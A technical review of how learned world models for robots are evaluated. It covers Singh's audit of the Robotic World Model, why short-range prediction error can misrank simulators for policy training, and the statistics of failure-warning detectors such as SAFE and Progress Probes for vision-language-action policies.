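Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. When likelihood was measured on data from expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to lead to more reward, with many exceptions. When it was measured on data covering the whole range of states, likelihood had no clear relationship to reward. They then took one cart model and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. Because they searched for this result deliberately, it shows that a model can become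 less useful without becoming less accurate, but not how often this happens.

Ordinary policy training can produce a similar result by accident. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, note that a policy may steer toward the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may never take the actions that would expose an inaccurate model's errors. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sort the proposed remedies into categories.

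In two recent studies, a world model's prediction error was also an unreliable guide to planning, where a program uses the model to choose its actions as it goes. In *DDP-WM* (2026), which used a simulated pushing task called Push-T, removing the module that predicts the background raised the five-step error only from 361 wrong pixels to 427, but reduced planning success from 98% to 70%. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of a model called LeWorldModel, compared three checkpoints whose one-step errors differed up to sevenfold. The more accurate checkpoints planned better when the goal was near, but when the goal was farther away, the two most accurate did worse than random actions. The amount of history each checkpoint received may also explain this, and the paper acknowledges that three checkpoints aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

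There is much less evidence about policies trained inside a model. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks, of which only four turn predictions into actions and score the outcome. The most detailed case is Singh's *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, a November 2026 preprint on the Robotic World Model. Singh tested whether several checks could identify simulators that forecast well, then whether the same checks could identify simulators that produce walking policies.

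### The simulator and four ways to check it

*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) describes a network that predicts a robot's next state from its last 32 states and joint commands. For the ANYmal D robot, the state covers the body's motion and tilt, and the angle, speed and torque of each of the 12 joints. In training, the network predicts eight steps ahead, using its own predictions as inputs, and the loss counts the error at every step. Teacher forcing, a common alternative, supplies the true previous state at each step, so the network's inputs never contain its own errors.

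A policy then trains on 4,096 simulated robots, each running for 100 steps (two seconds of motion) per update. Li and colleagues report that the resulting policies worked on a physical ANYmal D and on a humanoid robot. They also warn that a policy can exploit the network's errors during training, and that long forecasts make these errors worse.

Singh compared four checks that a developer could run before training a policy.

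| Check | How it works | Does it need a recording of what happened next? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step error | Predict each next state from the true recorded history and average the errors | Yes |
| Eight-step error | Average the errors over an eight-step forecast in which each prediction builds on the last | Yes |
| Error growth rate | Start two copies of the simulator from almost identical internal states, give them the same commands and measure how fast they diverge | No |
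| Kinematic residual | Compare each predicted change in a joint's angle with the change that its predicted speed implies | No |

At a growth rate of *λ* per second, a small gap between the two copies is multiplied by *e*<sup>*λt*</sup> after *t* seconds. Singh's models trained to predict one step ahead had an average rate of +0.61, so a gap would grow to 3.4 times its original size over two seconds. Models trained on 32-step forecasts had a rate of −1.38, which would shrink the gap to 6% of its original size over the same time. These models had learned to correct errors that do not arise in one-step training.

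The kinematic residual measures the gap between the joint movement a simulator predicts and the movement implied by its predicted speed. A step lasts a fiftieth of a second, so a joint turning at one radian per second should move 0.02 radians per step. If the simulator predicts that speed but moves the joint 0.05 radians, its forecast is inconsistent. This check could be very useful because it needs no recording, and a policy in training soon reaches states for which none exists.

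### Ranking simulators by their long forecasts

The target outcome in Singh's first test was the forecast error over 100 steps, the length used in policy training. The table gives the rank correlation between each check and this error.

| Check | Main pool (97 simulators) | Second pool (255 simulators) |
|---|---|---|
| One-step error | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Eight-step error | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Growth rate | 0.80 | 0.67 |
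| Kinematic residual | 0.95 | 0.96 |

In a registered comparison in the main pool, the growth rate beat one-step error by 0.48 (97.5% interval 0.20 to 0.79). The order reversed in the second pool, where one-step error beat the growth rate by 0.12 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.22), even though the robot, the recording and the checks were the same.

The conclusion changed because the pools contained different kinds of simulator. In the main pool, Singh had trained 57 of the 97 simulators separately with different settings, nine of them with one-step training. The other 40 were compressed copies, made by rounding a trained network's weights, setting the smallest weights to zero (pruning) or removing units. In the second pool, 200 of the 255 simulators were compressed copies.

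One-step error is misleading for comparing training methods, because one-step training produces the lowest error one step ahead and the highest over 100 steps. Among the 57 trained simulators, the correlation between one-step error and long-range error was −0.50. One-step error predicts long-range error well for compressed copies (a correlation of 0.89 in the main pool), because compression usually adds error at every forecast length. The growth rate identifies models trained one step ahead but works poorly for compressed copies. Pruning 30% of the weights changed it by only 0.03 per second, which Singh could not distinguish from zero.

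Both verdicts can therefore be right. Whether the growth rate is a better check than one-step error depends on how the simulators differ, and choosing between training methods is a different problem from choosing how far to shrink a finished model. A claim about either check should specify how the simulators it was tested on differed. Simply adding more simulators would not have helped, and could have hidden this dependence if they had all been of the same kind.

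Results from three small pools of other network designs are consistent with this. One-step error correlated with long-range error at −0.69 and −0.61 in two of the pools and at +0.88 in the third. In the third design, teacher forcing improved predictions one step ahead without worsening those over 100 steps, so one-step error was not a misleading check.

When a recording is available, measuring error over a longer forecast seems to be the simplest remedy. Eight-step error did well in both recurrent pools. The growth rate never clearly beat it, and did clearly worse in the second pool. A low growth rate is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a simulator can damp its errors and still settle on a wrong prediction. Of the 17 simulators in the main pool that were less accurate over 100 steps than a forecast of no change, 15 had a growth rate of zero or below.

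The kinematic residual had the highest correlations, but Singh measured them with the recorded commands. When the original developers' policy chose the commands in response to the simulator's predictions, the residual's correlation in the main pool fell from 0.95 to 0.83 (interval for the drop, 0.05 to 0.22). Adding small random noise to the recorded commands didn't produce the same drop. Some loss is unsurprising, because the residual now describes motion under the policy while the target is still the error under recorded commands. Letting the policy choose the commands is closer to how a developer would use the residual, and a correlation of 0.83 is still high.

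All these intervals are probably too narrow, because many of the simulators are copies of the same parents and the main pool's long forecasts rest on only four independent trajectories. Resampling parents and trajectories together made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide and left 3 of the 13 registered verdicts on the two main pools unresolved.

### A rule tied to the wrong forecast length

Singh had already withdrawn a claim because of choosing the wrong forecast length. The eight-step comparison of training methods, which Singh later repeated over 368 steps, initially favoured training on the network's own forecasts over teacher forcing, as Li and colleagues had reported. But that result relied on overlapping trajectories. With independent trajectories, the rule returned "cannot be settled" for all eight combinations of data, trajectory length and error measure.

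The two methods differ little at eight steps, although that was a natural length to choose. Teacher forcing has 10% less error than the other method at one step, but 1.5 times as much at 24, twice as much at 100 and five times as much at 368. The 368-step test showed that the withdrawn result was in the right direction, but the evidence for it had been too weak. Counting the data more strictly could not fix a test at a length where there was little difference to detect.

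### Compression that was safe on one model only

For compressed simulators, Singh measured how much skill a copy retains. The baseline is a forecast that nothing will change. If the original model beats this baseline by *S*(*h*) over *h* steps, and compression adds an error of Δ(*h*), the retained skill is

*K*(*h*) = 1 − Δ(*h*)/*S*(*h*)

A value of 100% means compression did no harm, and a negative value means the copy is worse than the baseline. The table gives the results for copies of 25 simulators that Singh trained, tested on 20 trajectories not used to train the simulators.

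| Forecast length | Rounded to 8 bits | 20% pruned | 30% pruned | 30% pruned, then trained briefly again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 99.7% | 97.4% | 90% | 102% |
| 24 steps | 99.3% | 95% | 83% | 101% |
| 100 steps | 97% | 80% | 39% | 102% |
| 368 steps | 95% | 57% | −41% | 104% |

Rounding to 8 bits appears safe at every length for the rebuilt models, but not for the checkpoint that the original developers released. When Singh rounded that checkpoint, its 100-step error rose from 0.40 to 1.21. The baseline's error was 0.80, so the formula gives a retained skill of about −100%, compared with 97% for the rebuilt models. Pruning 20% of the released checkpoint's weights gave about −130%, compared with 80% for the rebuilt models.

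Singh did not investigate the cause. There are several possible explanations, since the released checkpoint has five predictors on a shared network and was trained on a different, much larger dataset. Rounding also more than tripled the one-step error, from 0.083 to 0.286, so the damage could be found without a longer forecast. The compression claim did not transfer to a model with a different training history, and checking that model directly would have shown this within seconds.

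### Ranking simulators by whether their policies walk

Long-range forecast accuracy measures only the world model. To find out what it means for policies trained in that model, Singh built a model of ANYmal D in MuJoCo, a physics engine, and used it in place of a real robot. Singh first required the original developers' policy to walk in MuJoCo, and it fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

A pilot study first suggested that an accurate simulator can still produce a poor policy. Three of Singh's rebuilt simulators were accurate on held-out recordings, but the policies trained in them fell in every MuJoCo episode. A policy trained in the released simulator fell in 10% of its episodes. The rebuilt simulators had predicted rewards of 3.79 to 5.13 for their policies, while the released simulator had predicted 2.07.

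The recordings were probably part of the problem. None of their 10,000 rows includes a fall, so the simulator had no examples of failure to learn from, and fewer than 1 in 400 of its simulated episodes ended in a fall. The failed policies also reached states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those the developers' policy visits, and the simulator's error on recorded walking provides no information about its predictions in those states.

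For the registered test, Singh trained two policies in the released simulator and two in each of eight compressed copies of it. The rank correlation between 100-step error and policy quality was 0.23, with an interval from −0.87 to 0.81, so the result was inconclusive. The comparisons of the growth rate with one-step error and of the residual with eight-step error were also inconclusive.

The outcome measure was also faulty. Singh had registered the training reward, recalculated from the motion in MuJoCo, and this reward can rank a robot that only stands still above one that walks but often falls. Singh later introduced a walking score, which gives each step the value

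exp(−(‖*v* − *c*‖² + (*ω* − *c*<sub>ω</sub>)²)/0.25)

where *v* and *ω* are the body's horizontal velocity and turning rate, and *c* and *c*<sub>ω</sub> are the commanded values. A robot that moves at exactly the right speed scores 1, and one that is off by 0.5 metres per second scores *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.37. Every step after a fall scores zero. Standing still averages 0.069, and the developers' own policy averages 0.942.

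| Simulator | Registered reward | Episodes with a fall | Walking scores of the two policies | 100-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 16.8 | 37% | 0.61, 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 10% of weights pruned | 9.4 | 38% | 0.25, 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 2.7 | 52% | 0.06, 0.06 | 1.21 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 9.9 | 0% | 0.07, 0.07 | 7.56 |

The copy with half its weights pruned ranked third of nine on the registered reward, ahead of the lightly pruned copy whose policies could walk. The half-pruned copy's policies never moved, so they never fell. Registering the reward could not prevent this fault, but running a few obviously useless policies beforehand, including one that stands still, would have exposed it.

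The released model and its two most lightly compressed copies produced policies that walked, as measured by the walking score, and the other six simulators did not. The same three simulators had the lowest prediction errors. This supports using prediction error, but Singh noticed the pattern only afterwards, and all nine simulators are versions of one model that differ only in compression, where one-step error had already worked well.

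Results from simulators trained from scratch were less favourable to the claim. Singh generated 6 million steps of motion in MuJoCo and trained new simulators on them. One predicted MuJoCo's physics more accurately than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but the developers' policy fell in 39% of episodes inside it, compared with none inside the released model. Another was more accurate than the released model one step ahead, but the policy trained in it learned to end every simulated episode almost immediately. The training reward penalises disagreement among the simulator's five predictors, and they disagreed so much that ending the episode earned more reward than continuing to walk.

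This failure is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that accuracy predicts policy quality. Singh later found that the new simulators' training had given too little weight to parts of the state, such as body tilt, and had covered only a tenth to a fifth of the data. Even an accurate simulator can train policies badly if a penalty has the wrong scale.

### More accurate after fine-tuning, but worse for training policies

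Singh's final study avoided these mistakes by starting from the released simulator, which was known to work, and changing it slightly. Singh fine-tuned it on MuJoCo data and tested copies saved after 5 to 320 training steps. The runs also varied in learning rate, data and how far ahead the simulator had to predict. Singh trained two or three policies in each of 18 copies, and counted a copy as failed if most of its policies had a walking score below 0.15.

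All 18 fine-tuned copies of the world model had lower one-step and eight-step errors than the original on recordings of the developers' policy walking in MuJoCo, but 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to cause failure in every run. At a tenth of that rate, copies still worked after 80 steps but not after 160. Selecting the three world models with the lowest one-step or eight-step error would have yielded three failures. Their average walking score was more than 0.5 below the 0.60 average of the three that walked best.

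Only two of the 18 copies had a lower 100-step error than the original, so longer forecasts were less misleading. The registered test of whether this error ranks the 19 simulators (the original and its copies) by how well the policies trained in them walk was again inconclusive, with a correlation of 0.16 and an interval from −0.34 to 0.65. The main comparisons involving the growth rate and the kinematic residual were also inconclusive.

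Singh's walk test runs a trusted policy, here the developers' own, inside the simulator, where it chooses its commands from the simulated states. Singh recorded how well the simulated robot followed those commands and how much the five predictors disagreed. These measures had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84, respectively, with the walking scores of the policies trained in each simulator. In registered secondary comparisons, these correlations were higher than that of eight-step error by 1.22 and 1.26.

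These leads exceed 1, the maximum possible correlation, because eight-step error ranked the simulators partly in reverse, with a correlation of about −0.43. The walk test would have led an uninformative check by about 0.8. Singh gives this as a reason for caution and adds that the intervals are too narrow, because the search for the point of failure was designed to select copies close to it.

A more serious concern is that the walk test may measure only how far fine-tuning has moved a simulator from the original. The developers' policy suits the original simulator, so it may do worse in any altered copy, while the same alterations separately make the copy worse for training. Singh's published scores allow a rough check. Multiplying the number of fine-tuning steps by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how much each copy has changed, without running the simulator. Its rank correlation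 with walking is also 0.79, with better walking in copies that had less fine-tuning. This calculation was made with the results already known, and it doesn't prove that the walk test measures nothing else, but choosing the least altered copy would have worked about as well as using the test.

The result also depends on which simulators are included. When Singh added the eight compressed copies, making 27 simulators, one-step and eight-step error no longer ranked the simulators in reverse, and 100-step error had a correlation of 0.47 with walking (interval 0.08 to 0.78). Most compressed copies have both large errors and poor policies, so they create the expected relationship. Adding compressed copies also made one-step error look better in the forecasting test.

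The evidence for the whole case is narrow. Singh worked alone, with AI assistance, on one robot with one gait on flat ground, and no other group has reproduced the results. The MuJoCo model is home-built, and nothing ran on hardware. The registration times come from Singh's own files, and no outside archive yet holds those for the policy studies. The policies had only 500 training updates, and even the best policies in the nine-simulator study fell in about a third of their episodes. All the simulators that produced walking policies descend from one released checkpoint. The results can refute the general claim that lower short-range error means better policies, because a few clear counterexamples are enough, but they can't establish how often the claim fails in other systems. Li and colleagues' hardware results suggest that the original method works when its developers train it at full scale.

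### What open-loop error is still good for

In their June 2026 position paper, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues arrange evaluations in eight levels, from whether a generated video looks plausible (L0) to whether using the model improves a policy (L7). Open-loop error, which measures predictions against recorded futures, belongs to L1. They call it a "useful sanity check" but recommend reporting it only as an auxiliary diagnostic for models intended to support robot decisions. They also argue that good results at the lower levels should not compensate for failure at the higher ones.

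Instead they emphasize tests of what happens when a policy uses the model, including one they call the exploitability gap:

XGap = *Ĵ*(*π̂*) − *J*(*π̂*)

Here *π̂* is a policy optimized inside the model, *Ĵ* is the total reward the model predicts for it, and *J* is the total it actually earns. A large positive gap, *Ĵ* − *J*, means the policy has learned to exploit the model's errors. In about forty papers that seemed most likely to make claims about decisions, Yu and colleagues found essentially none that reported this gap, though they took the counts from their own tables and did not check every appendix.

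Singh's results illustrate why the policy must be optimized inside the model, since a fixed policy cannot learn a simulator's weaknesses. When the developers' fixed policy ran in the main pool's simulators, simulators with larger errors predicted lower rewards (a correlation of −0.86), so predicted reward was a fairly good guide to accuracy. In the pilot study, where each policy had trained inside its simulator, the simulators that predicted the highest rewards produced policies that always fell.

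The position paper's more recent evidence is less direct. It cites two benchmarks in which the quality of generated videos did not match their usefulness to a robot. This is a good reason to distrust attractive videos, but errors in joint angles and body speed measure something much closer to what a walking policy needs. The fine-tuning study is better evidence against relying on those errors, although it comes from a single source.

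Open-loop error is still worth measuring, partly because it requires no policy training. On Singh's laptop, training one policy took about two hours, and the fine-tuning study took 53. Open-loop error can also help reject bad simulators. In the nine-simulator study, all six simulators that failed had higher error over 100 steps than a baseline that assumes no change, and the three that produced walking policies had lower error. Rejecting simulators that did worse than this baseline would have avoided two thirds of the policy training without losing a good simulator. But this rule comes from hindsight, so it needs to be tested on new simulators that differ in more than compression.

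Policy success also depends on the reward, the penalty for disagreement and the amount of training. A policy's success rate therefore doesn't reveal why it failed, whereas error on recorded data depends only on the simulator. Some claims are about the forecasts themselves, such as Li and colleagues' claim that training on the network's own predictions improves long forecasts. For these claims, open-loop error at the right forecast length is the target outcome, so no more elaborate test is needed.

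Yu and colleagues accept a substitute measure once researchers have tested it against the outcome of interest, but they object to assuming that the relationship holds. For simulators meant to train policies, such a test would compare the simulators' errors with the performance of policies trained in them, using simulators from several independent sources. Singh's strongest evidence for the walk test also lacks such a comparison, so researchers should make one before replacing open-loop error with the walk test.

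## Claims that a signal warns of failure

A warning signal is a number, computed while a robot works, that is meant to rise when a run is going wrong. It may come from the robot's motion, disagreement among several predictions, or the policy's activations (the values inside its network). A warning signal has to separate good runs from bad runs of the same policy before the run ends, whereas a ranking test only has to compare policies.

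Researchers often make four claims about a signal that warns of failure: it ranks failed runs above successful ones, it rises early enough to act on, it supports an accurate alarm, and responding to the alarm improves the outcome. Each claim needs its own test. A signal that peaks only after a robot has dropped a glass can rank the runs perfectly but comes too late to prevent the failure. An early and accurate alarm may still not help if the only response is to stop the robot halfway through pouring.

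| Claim | Measure | A trivial method to beat |
|---|---|---|
| The signal ranks risky cases above safe ones | AUROC, or rank correlation with the error | Counting the steps so far |
| Its size is calibrated | Coverage at each forecast length | A fixed margin for each forecast length |
| It raises an alarm early enough | Share of failures caught in time, at a stated false-alarm rate | An alarm at a fixed time |
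| Acting on the alarm helps | Success with the response, against success without it | The same number of interventions on a fixed schedule |

The AUROC measures how often a failed run scores higher than a successful one. Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.6, and two successful runs score 0.7 and 0.2. The failed run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

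Coverage measures whether a model's predicted uncertainty is the right size. If a model predicts a value with a standard deviation (sigma), its coverage at one sigma is the share of outcomes that fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. For a calibrated estimate with bell-shaped errors, coverage should be about 68%. Much lower coverage means the model is overconfident.

An alarm also needs a threshold. The false-alarm rate should be the share of successful runs in which the signal crosses that threshold at least once. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful 100-step runs would contain at least one. The true figure would be lower because successive steps of a real run resemble each other, but the rate per step still can't be used as the rate per run.

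### How the failure rate changes what an alarm means

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. If a share *p* of runs fail, and the detector catches a share *c* of the failures and has a false-alarm rate *f*, then

share of alarms that are right = *pc* / [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The table applies this to a detector that catches 80% of failures with 10% false alarms, over 1,000 runs.

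| Runs that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Only the failure rate differs between the rows; the detector is equally good in each, and its AUROC could be the same. A test set in which half the runs fail is an efficient way to estimate *c* and *f*, but the share of correct alarms in that set won't apply to a robot that rarely fails.

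Failure rates differ a lot between policies, even on the same tasks. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), OpenVLA succeeded in 51.0% of runs on LIBERO-10 (also called LIBERO-Long), and π0 succeeded in 84.2%. At these rates, 88% of the alarms from the detector in the table would be correct on OpenVLA, compared with 60% on π0.

A change of scene can also change the failure rate. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that occlusion, which hides part of the camera's view, cut success from 57% to 17%. If *c* and *f* stayed the same, the share of correct alarms would rise from 86% to 98%. This rise would not show that the detector was better, since an alarm that was always on would be right 83% of the time. *c* and *f* might also change, because a detector that uses the policy's activations depends on the same obscured images.

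When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate has to be known precisely, which takes many successful runs. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) describes an alarm for sensor faults on legged robots. The alarm's threshold was the highest value its signal reached in 128 fault-free episodes. In later tests, the alarm went off in 454 of 640 faulty episodes (71%) and in none of 64 new fault-free ones. That is a good result, but zero alarms in 64 episodes is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 5.7%. At that rate, if one episode in a hundred had a fault, only 11% of alarms would occur in faulty episodes. No alarms in 640 fault-free episodes would have brought the upper limit below 1%.

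### Two detectors that use the policy's activations

*SAFE* (NeurIPS 2025) introduced a detector of the same name that has become a standard baseline. The detector is a small network that takes activations from a VLA's last layer and outputs a failure score at every step. It learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when each failure began.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method for setting limits from past cases. The team ran the detector on successful runs and set a limit, which can vary over the course of a run, so that a chosen share of them, say 90%, score below it throughout. A new successful run should also stay below the limit with about 90% probability, provided that it is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that nobody could tell from the data which came first. A new task breaks this condition. The method also doesn't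 guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, took a different approach that needs no failed runs. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to estimate how much of the task remains. In a successful demonstration of *T* steps, the correct answer at step *t* is 1 − *t*/*T*. With *μ* as the average length of a successful demonstration, the warning score is

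*s* = estimated share remaining − (1 − *t*/*μ*)

If the probe estimates that 80% of the task remains when half the usual time has passed, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A high score means the robot is behind schedule.

| | SAFE | Progress Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and a reproduction of π0 | π0.5 |
| Tasks kept from the detector, in simulation | 3 of 10 in LIBERO-10, and 1 of 4 for each of two robots in SIMPLER | 3 of 6 in VLABench, in all 20 combinations |
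| Tasks kept from the detector, on a real Franka arm | 3 of 13 | 3 of 6, in all 20 combinations |
| Runs used to set the threshold | Successful runs of the training tasks | Demonstrations held back from fitting the probe |
| Transfer left untested | To another robot body, or from simulation to a real robot | To another family of policies |

Both studies test detectors on tasks that were not in the detectors' training data, but the policies had mostly been trained on those tasks. SAFE's LIBERO tests used policies already fine-tuned on LIBERO, and Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on all the tasks they later called unseen. Detection may be easier on tasks the policy has learned well. SAFE's trials on the real arm are a better test because the team used a released checkpoint without training it further on their 13 tasks.

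SAFE also set the threshold on the same runs it had used to choose the detector's settings and method of combining activations. It did not use the held-out tasks for either choice, so they remain a fair test of the detector's ranking.

On those tasks, SAFE-MLP, the simpler of SAFE's two versions, had an average AUROC of 0.78 in simulation, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative method and 0.81 for SAFE-MLP on the training tasks. But for π0 on LIBERO, variation in the gripper command over ten sampled actions scored 0.75, slightly above SAFE-MLP's 0.73, though sampling ten actions slows the policy down.

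Progress Probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 over whole simulated runs and 0.90 on held-out tasks, about the same as SAFE-MLP's 0.93 and 0.90 in that comparison. On the real arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues scored individual time steps and report 0.78 with all tasks and 0.81 on held-out ones. These real-arm figures are less reliable because each task had only ten failed runs. The mean of the six per-task values is also 0.72, not the reported 0.78. For pouring coffee beans, the AUROC was 0.26 when the probe had trained on the task and 0.84 when it had not, which probably reflects instability.

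### Early enough for what?

An AUROC computed over whole runs can't show that a warning came early. Both studies took the highest score in each run, so a detector that reacts only at the last step can score as well as one that reacts early.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore measured timing separately. They allowed 5% false alarms and counted the simulated failures that Progress Probes had caught at different points. It had caught none after a quarter of the episode, 19% after half and 64% by the end. On average, its alarms came 60% of the way through. Even the 5% false-alarm rate is probably optimistic, since a threshold carried over from demonstrations would be unlikely to give exactly that rate for every method. The team most likely set the threshold using the evaluation runs.

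The SAFE team had people mark when each failure happened and compared those times with the average alarm time. They conclude that SAFE can warn early and "potentially before the failure happens". *FailureSpot* (2026) makes a similar comparison under a harder split, training on three LIBERO-10 tasks and holding out seven, and scores every time step instead of the run as a whole.

Studies differ on what counts as an early warning. *Early Warning Signals* uses "early" for a score associated with steps in a fixed window before a logged failure, but the robot may already be unable to recover during those steps. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) uses a more useful deadline, the point at which the robot can no longer recover. It reports that features extracted from OpenVLA's activations can predict failure before then. The warning must also leave time to respond, so if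 a person needs four seconds to take over, the alarm must come at least four seconds before that point.

### The step counter inside the score

The formula for Progress Probes contains the elapsed time *t*, so the score could separate failed runs from successful ones even if the probe were broken. If the probe always estimated that half the task remained, the score would be *t*/*μ* − 0.5, which simply increases with elapsed time. If successful runs end when the task is complete and failed ones continue to the time limit, nearly every failed run would then have a higher maximum score than any successful one, and the AUROC would be close to 1.

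SAFE-MLP has a similar weakness. Its score is a running total that rises at every step, so a longer run has more chances to reach a high score.

Scoring individual steps doesn't remove the problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked every step after the onset of a failure as failed, so failed steps tend to come late in a run. A step counter would classify some of them correctly without using the activations.

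Neither study's main comparison includes a step counter. There is some evidence that the scores in Progress Probes depend on more than elapsed time. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the activations of other networks, none of them trained to output actions. These probes scored between 0.61 and 0.88 in simulation, against 0.93 for the probe on π0.5's activations. Elapsed time is the same for every network, so the differences in score must come from the activations. But a bad probe can cancel out the useful part of the elapsed time, so these results can't show what a step counter would have scored. Testing a step counter would take a few minutes. Comparing failed and successful runs only at the same elapsed time would remove the counter's advantage.

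### SAFE in changed conditions

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tests SAFE with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. It also presents a version that includes altered scenes and instructions in the detector's training and in the runs used to set its threshold.

Their main score is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught:

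F1 = 2 × (share right × share caught) / (share right + share caught)

The evaluation included a trivial baseline that always predicts failure. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the failure rate *p*, so its F1 score is 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

| Policy and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
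| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFE scored 0.86 on OpenVLA, but always predicting failure would score 0.83 because about 71% of those runs failed. On the real arm, SAFE did worse than this baseline for both policies. SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, but it was still well below the baseline for π0 on the real arm.

This doesn't show that SAFE's scores contain no information. F1 doesn't count successful runs in which the alarm correctly stays silent, and a robot whose alarm is always on would never finish a task. Rajaprakash and colleagues also averaged F1 over nine thresholds, some so strict that they catch few failures. Their "ROC-AUC" figures don't settle the matter either, because they come from the same nine thresholds. Always predicting failure scores 0 on their measure, whereas a constant score has an ordinary AUROC of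 0.5.

Training a detector on cluttered tables and reworded instructions improves it, but also makes these changes part of its development setting. Success on more changes of the same kind is then weaker evidence that the detector will handle a change nobody anticipated. The paper acknowledges that performance may still drop outside the range of its altered examples.

### Signals that depend on the policy's architecture

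*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether warning signals that need only a policy's commands work across three small policies in simulation. VQ-BeT chooses from a learned set of discrete movements, Diffusion Policy gradually refines random noise into a smooth motion, and ACT predicts chunks of continuous actions. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy ran on Push-T, and ACT ran on a task for ALOHA, a two-armed robot. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

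| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the motion reverses direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Violations of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The clearest result in Gupta's study is that jerk predicts failure well for VQ-BeT but no better than chance for Diffusion Policy on the same task. The 95% intervals are far apart (0.81 to 0.94 for VQ-BeT and 0.30 to 0.54 for Diffusion Policy), so a jerk alarm validated on VQ-BeT would have been unreliable for Diffusion Policy. Gupta's explanation is that Diffusion Policy fails with smooth but stalled motion. This is plausible and fits Mai and colleagues' finding that an arm that barely moves has low jerk, but Gupta's own measure of stalling did not predict failure either (0.50).

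The broader claims go further than the evidence. Gupta describes jerk as becoming less predictive along a scale from discrete to continuous policies, but the scale has only three points, each a single checkpoint, and ACT differs from the others in task and robot as well as architecture. Gupta also calls direction reversals a universal predictor, but working on three checkpoints is too little to show that. The paper recommends jerk for OpenVLA, which it did not test, though it lists this gap among its limitations.

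These signals are not early alarms either, because Gupta computed each one over the complete episode. A policy that gets stuck may jitter back and forth for the rest of the episode. Frequent reversals would then result from the failure, and an operator would see them too late.

### Right order, wrong size

RWM-U, the follow-up to the Robotic World Model, provides the clearest example of a signal that ranks well but has the wrong magnitude. It measures uncertainty by the disagreement among its ensemble of five predictors. The training reward penalises this disagreement to keep the policy away from states where the model's predictions are uncertain.

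On the released checkpoint, Singh found that disagreement had a rank correlation of +0.90 with the actual error over forecasts of 100 steps. Its coverage at one sigma was 4.6%, where 68% is expected. The two results are compatible because a rank correlation doesn't depend on the size of the disagreement.

Part of the +0.90 correlation arises because error and disagreement both grow as a forecast gets longer. On this checkpoint, as on Singh's own models, disagreement still ranked errors better than a step counter did at every forecast length from eight steps on. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* reports that a correlation of 0.42 remains when the trajectory and forecast step are held fixed, and a step counter can't provide this part.

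Singh found three reasons why the predictors' disagreement implied the wrong size of error. One already affects predictions a single step ahead, before errors can build up. The squared error at that step was 174 times what the disagreement implied (interval 82 to 255). Predictors trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and their disagreement doesn't include mistakes they share.

The network's design makes this worse. The five predictors are small output layers on one shared network, so they have 89% of their parameters in common. For comparison, Singh trained ensembles of fully separate models. On 20 held-out trajectories, their disagreement at 100 steps was 1.8 times closer to the right size, though some of the gain may come from their larger total number of parameters.

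The remaining cause is how the released evaluation code makes long forecasts. After each step, it averages the five predictions and gives the average to all five predictors as their next input. Their disagreement therefore reflects only one step, while the error accumulates over all steps. When Singh instead let each predictor continue from its own predictions, this closed about three quarters of the gap between disagreement and error, measured on a logarithmic scale. Coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%, still less than half of what it should be. This averaging may matter less in policy training, where the released code follows one predictor per simulated robot, but Singh did not test that procedure.

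The disagreement would have to be multiplied by 6.6 to give the right coverage at one step, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368, so no single penalty weight in RWM-U can correct it at all three. A constant error in size would be harmless, since RWM-U's developers could give the penalty more weight.

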